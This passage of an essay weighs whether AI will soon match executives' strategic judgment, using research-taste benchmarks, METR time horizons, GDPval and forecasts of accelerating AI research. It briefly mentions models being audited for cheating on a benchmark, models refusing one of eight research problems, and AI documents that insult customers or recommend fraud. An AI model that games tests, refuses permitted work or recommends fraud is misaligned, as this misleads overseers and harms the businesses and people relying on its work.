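multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers across problems using a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 1 give 2 rather than 2.5.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. An AI auditor found no cheating in the Opus 5.5 submissions that counted. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be slower than the experts. Both models refused to work on one of the eight problems, so their scores cover only seven.

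This is strong evidence that a model can match or beat good researchers at deciding which experiment to run next. But it is evidence of speed more than quality, because a model gets a higher multiplier by reaching a given score sooner, not by ending with a better answer. The models' final scores have improved far more slowly than their multipliers.

The problems also suit machines, because the designers chose ones with quick feedback and easily verified results, and each comes with a number to improve. A model that begins with a poor experiment gets the result within hours and tries something else. For the appliance manufacturer, the nearest equivalent is adjusting prices in Brazil each week. Somebody has already decided which problem is worth solving before the test begins.

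Models did much worse when they needed an original idea, even in the same field. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as useful as one from a new paper the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. This early version compared the models with only one human technique, so another might have given a quite different figure.

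### Which proposal is better?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests an earlier step in the research process, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A wrong choice at this stage can waste months. Most of these proposals have no measured result, so the proposal that experienced researchers preferred counts as the right answer.

Researchers often disagree about which proposals are better, and the benchmark's design tries to account for that. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four safety researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent among revised preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs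 of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also leading models at the time, performed near chance.

The noise in the labels makes the gap between people and models look smaller than it is. Suppose that each researcher independently sides with the field's settled view with probability a. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

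a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

which gives a ≈ 0.87. A model that sided with the settled view with probability m would match a researcher's label with probability 0.87m + 0.13(1 − m). For Fable 5 this equals 0.60, so m is about 0.64. On these assumptions, the comparison is 64 percent against 87 percent, and even a perfect model would score only 87 percent on the test.

But 92 pairs is a small sample. Guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent 95 percent of the time. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range, and the best score among many models is more likely to be partly luck. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), her post on the results, reports that Astra scored below chance and the other two near it. Baig and colleagues warn that so few pairs can't rank the models reliably, but the rerun gives no sign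 that newer models have caught up with people.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their scores, while the models could not. The reply conceded this but argued that varying how long a model reasons is a more principled way to give it extra thought. Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort. I think the objection has some force, because a colleague can raise a point that thinking longer alone would miss. It would be simple to let two different models argue about each pair before they answer.

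### How both results can be true

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which experiment to run next | Which of two proposals is better |
| Feedback | After every experiment | None |
| Right answer | Measured score on hidden data | Experienced researchers' preference |
| Best model | Claude Opus 5.5: 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts | Claude Fable 5: 60%, against 77% for people |

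The most important difference between TasteVal and TASTE is probably feedback. In TasteVal, a model can start with mediocre judgment and improve its plan after each result, while in TASTE it has to judge once, from a description. A board deciding about Brazil also has to judge once from a description, but it bears the consequences of its decision.

The tests also define a right answer differently, so a model could fail TASTE by being right when the researchers were wrong. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings of AI-generated ideas from 6,749 scientists and found that the scientists favoured ideas resembling their own and valued likely truth over novelty. A small model trained on these ratings predicted scientists' opinions better than leading models did. A future model could therefore raise its TASTE score by learning what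 safety researchers like, without getting better at recognising which research will succeed.

Carrying out the proposals would show who was right, and *rTaste* (2026) did something close to this. Agents read a recent paper and proposed follow-up experiments, and the study compared their expectations with the outcome of every proposal. The experiment an agent ranked first was the most valuable more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it was better than the one the agent had written down first. The agents predicted outcomes better than a base rate did, but reading and searching didn't measurably improve their predictions. So models' weakness at choosing shows up in experimental outcomes as well as in disagreements with experts, although in this study language models also judged which outcomes were most valuable.

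Another approach is to use ideas that have already been tried. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of research ideas, with benchmark results showing which idea in each pair worked better. Researchers could have experts and models judge the same pairs and compare how often each picked the better idea. This would work only for ideas whose value a benchmark can measure, which excludes much of the safety research in TASTE.

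A test in political science partly supports the idea that AI is good at deciding how to do research but bad at deciding what to research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar, without knowing which was which. They rated almost all the leading models released in 2026 above Snyder's papers on study design, but rated most of them lower on the value of their questions.

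The comparison of questions put the models at a disadvantage. A paper becomes highly cited partly because its question turned out to matter, so the models were competing with the best questions of Snyder's career, chosen with hindsight. The comparison of designs favoured the models, since some of the papers are decades old and methods have improved. The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, and Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a research question is defined well enough for AI to aim at.

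*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern. It gave six models a snapshot of the 2025 literature and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models took up similar tasks and methods to the human researchers, but they rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that people pursued. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, marked the AI proposals down most on their expected chance of success. The proposals with no counterpart in any human paper did worst, so they were probably poor ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed. Published papers also have an advantage in this comparison, because many human projects that failed never became papers.

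These results fit together better if a model's judgment depends on whether it can check its choice. Political scientists have well-known standards for a convincing research design, and a model can check a proposal against them before submitting it. In TasteVal, it can run the experiment. It has no similar way to check whether a question is important or whether an untried approach will work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a similar result, in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. The agents reliably found errors when they ran one another's code, but they had few new ideas.

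This reading is tentative, since it draws on studies of different models in different fields. If it is right, a model might advise the manufacturer well on a trial price cut in one Brazilian city, but badly on whether to be in the cheap oven business.

### Reports written to order

Outside research, many companies will first judge an AI by the documents it writes. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, is the best-known test of this. It covers 44 occupations, including financial managers, sales managers, and general and operations managers, but not chief executives. Professionals supply tasks from their own work, and others in the same occupation compare the AI's document with a person's without knowing which is which. At launch, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the person's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026,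 and the leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5.4.

These are impressive figures for document writing. But the graders only said which of two documents they preferred, so the figures don't mean that a model could replace 83 percent of a manager's work, or that its document was acceptable 83 percent of the time. According to the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, graders agreed with one another about 70 percent of the time, so the results depend a good deal on personal preference.

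A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. According to the same podcast, 2.7 percent of the AI's losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. If the AI lost half of its comparisons, about one document in 75 would contain such an error. Suppose each of the other 74 were worth $1,000 more to the company than a person's version, and the catastrophic one cost it $100,000. The company would lose $26,000 by using the AI. A person who reads each document before it goes out might catch the error, but the company would have to pay for that person's time.

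GDPval's main limitation as a measure of strategic judgment is the brief, which states what the document is for and usually supplies the files needed to write it. For the appliance manufacturer, a task might be "Using the attached accounts, write a plan to close the Brazilian subsidiary by June." An excellent answer would cover severance pay, unsold stock and the dealers' contracts, but somebody has already decided to leave Brazil, set the June deadline and picked the relevant accounts. A model that questioned the decision might lose the comparison for failing to deliver the plan.

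A test could leave more of this choice to the model by giving it all the company's files and asking what, if anything, the board should discuss. In some cases the right answer would be that nothing needs to change, so the test would also help identify models that always recommend something dramatic.

AI's results look worse on longer projects, even when the brief is clear. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance jobs in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the benchmark began. The gap between this result and GDPval's 83 percent reflects different models and very different jobs.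 Many of the freelance projects need 3D modeling or animation, so the results are a poor guide to how well an AI would write a strategy paper.

One of the hosts of *Justified Posteriors* objects more broadly that documents aren't the core of many office jobs, because much of the work is coordinating people. In the Brazilian case, the finance chief wants to stop the losses, while the marketing chief wants a presence in South America. They have to agree on what the company is trying to achieve there before anyone can write the plan, and a test that supplies the brief leaves out that step.

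## Do current trends justify saying "soon"?

The case for "soon" depends on how fast models are improving, because the AI-run café in Stockholm still loses money and no model has met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of that pace, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

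### How a time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all in software and AI research. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. One eight-hour task is to make a trading-strategy testing program 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each task they attempted is the average time of their successful attempts. AI agents tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

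For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. With natural logarithms, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^β.

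GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 137 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 percent horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. If the figure for GPT-5 is five, it has an 80 percent chance at about 27 minutes. Those are odds of 4, so 5^β = 4 and β is about 0.86. The rest of the curve follows:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's odds | GPT-5's chance of success |
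|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.34 | 25% |
| 40 hours | 0.08 | 8% |

The 50 percent success rate is an average over different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

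A board would want a success rate well above 50 percent. On the same curve, GPT-5's 95 percent horizon is under five minutes, although Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure that level with confidence.

### The pace so far

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days (95 percent interval 166 to 240), from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. It has since grown faster. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

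By then the tasks were becoming too short to measure the models' horizons precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update therefore added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to a report in The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, isn't evidence of a slowdown since January, because the tasks have changed.

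The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR (2026) also found in March that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. Multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

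These errors hardly affect whether "soon" is justified. Even if GPT-6 Astra's horizon were overestimated by a factor of 2.3, the trend would be only about four months behind where it appears to be. If the trend continues from a 40-hour working week in November 2026, two more doublings would bring the horizon to a month of work by mid-2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a month was mid-2029. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

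In a month, one person could write a thorough paper on leaving Brazil. If time horizons applied to such work, "soon" would be fair.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's original tasks are self-contained and well-specified, and a program can check the answers. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether a resource is limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on others of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

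The researchers also had agents work on METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A model with an eight-hour horizon is therefore more like a new hire working for eight hours than an experienced employee working that long. On the Brazilian question, the experienced employee would be a director who has known the dealers for ten years.

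Automatic checks also miss faults that people notice. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed one benchmark's automatic tests, for reasons such as poor quality.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The first result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of outside researchers' designs METR's researchers find useful, which may also be low.

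A shorter horizon on messy work doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth on other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, from very different starting points. If a model's horizon for strategy were a thousand times shorter than for software but doubled just as fast, strategy would be about ten doublings, or three years, behind.

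Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing between horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and figures from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks that models complete inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, the delay would be about 18 months. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026, so the delay may be getting longer.

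If the companies measured their own employees' working times, METR's finding about contractors could account for a factor of 5 to 18 of this gap, leaving a factor of only 2 to 7. That wouldn't explain why the gap grew, but the growth was recorded over only four months at one company.

### Twice as fast at what?

AI could also reach executive-level judgment sooner by speeding up AI research. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

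The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

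METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. It also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

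The assessment is good evidence that something has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much. It doesn't directly measure whether models' judgment about open-ended questions is also improving twice as fast. METR also distinguishes verifiable tasks from open-ended judgment when it describes single models. It called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" (METR, 2026).

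### Forecasts twenty years apart

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had polled AI experts and superforecasters in April and May and published their answers in June.

| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Be able to replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
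| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| FRI's experts, June 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, assuming it happens this century |
| FRI's superforecasters, June 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same assumption |

The forecasts differ partly because of their wording. The first covers one occupation, in which models can test many ideas by running experiments. FRI's question is about the last occupation in which AI overtakes people, so AI could outperform executives for years while, say, one kind of therapist still did better than any model. But the second forecast is nearly as broad as FRI's, so the two groups also disagree about the pace of progress.

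FRI's panel answered before METR's assessment came out, and forecasters have often underestimated AI. But the AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, so its forecast and METR's assessment aren't two independent reasons to expect rapid progress. The group's dates also move a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median date for a lesser milestone had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

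None of these forecasts is directly about executive decisions. Altman's 2025 guess that AI would do most of the work of running a division within a few years comes closest. A panel could answer a more useful question, such as whether, by 2030, the choices an AI makes in advance on a hundred market exits will turn out better than the boards' choices.

### The case that judgment will follow

Something like this has already happened in forecasting, where bots were far behind Metaculus's professional forecasters in 2025 but had caught up by the summer of 2026. Scores on very different benchmarks also tend to rise together.

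Human executives show that judgment can develop with little direct feedback. They make too few major decisions to learn much from them, so if they have good judgment, they must have acquired most of it from smaller decisions, colleagues and other companies' histories. A language model has been trained on far more of those histories than any executive has read, and it can also be trained on millions of smaller decisions.

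Faster AI research could then bring the improvement sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of overall progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). If the two matter about equally,

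rate of improvement in algorithms ∝ √(L × C)

With the same C, labour has to rise by a factor of four to nine, the square of two to three. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If each better model raises this figure again, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and such a system would presumably judge markets well too.

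The calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If algorithms account for half of progress, doubling the overall rate of progress takes nine times as much labour, but increasing it by 30% takes only about 2.6 times as much. The calculation also treats all research labour as alike. If AI makes experiments ten times faster but people still have to choose what to investigate, their choices may become the bottleneck.

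### The case that it won't

Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check each attempt within minutes. The results of a company's decision to leave a market take years to appear. Observing a thousand companies at once would provide more results but wouldn't shorten the wait.

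Developers can train on substitutes, such as experts' ratings or business simulations, but each may teach a skill other than strategic judgment. Some stronger models did worse than weaker ones in Back Bay Battery, which may be an early sign that general progress doesn't always improve strategic judgment. Models do well in TasteVal, where they get feedback on every experiment, but poorly in TASTE, where they get none.

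AI's success in forecasting fits this view, because forecasts turn out right or wrong and anyone can score them. If AI research speeds up, on this view, it will mostly speed up progress on what AI researchers can measure, so doubling the pace on checkable tasks would widen the gap between those tasks and strategic judgment.

This argument better explains why models choose badly between research proposals, since newer models score no higher on TASTE than older ones. It fits less well with METR's finding that models improved as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, although that finding covers only models up to early 2025 and tasks that a program could still score. The argument also proves less than it seems to, because an AI needs to outperform the people who now make strategic decisions, and they get just as little feedback.

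### What to watch for

The next year of data on real work should help answer this question. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. If the horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI also grows about tenfold, AI is improving as fast on messy work as on checkable work. If it only doubles, Naam's gap of 33 times will widen to more than 160, and extrapolating METR's chart to executive work will look much less reasonable.

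METR could also repeat its test-design task with each new model, mixing in people's designs without telling the staff which are which. A steady rise in the models' useful designs, without special training for the task, would be evidence of carry-over, as would better scores on new versions of TASTE in fields where developers have no benchmark to train on. If scores rose only on tests that had been public for a while, that would be evidence against carry-over. A similar test for business would have experienced managers and the leading models play a simulation with unfamiliar rules.

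AI companies could supply the most relevant evidence. Their managers regularly decide which research to fund and how to divide scarce computing power, and some results arrive within months. If people still made all those choices in 2028 while AI ran nearly all the experiments, it would suggest that AI's judgment had lagged behind its ability to run experiments, though the companies might keep people in charge for other reasons. To remove that doubt, a company could record its best model's choice before each decision. Once the results were in, outside researchers could compare that choice with the managers' without knowing who had made which. The company would occasionally have to fund both options to learn how the rejected one would have turned out.
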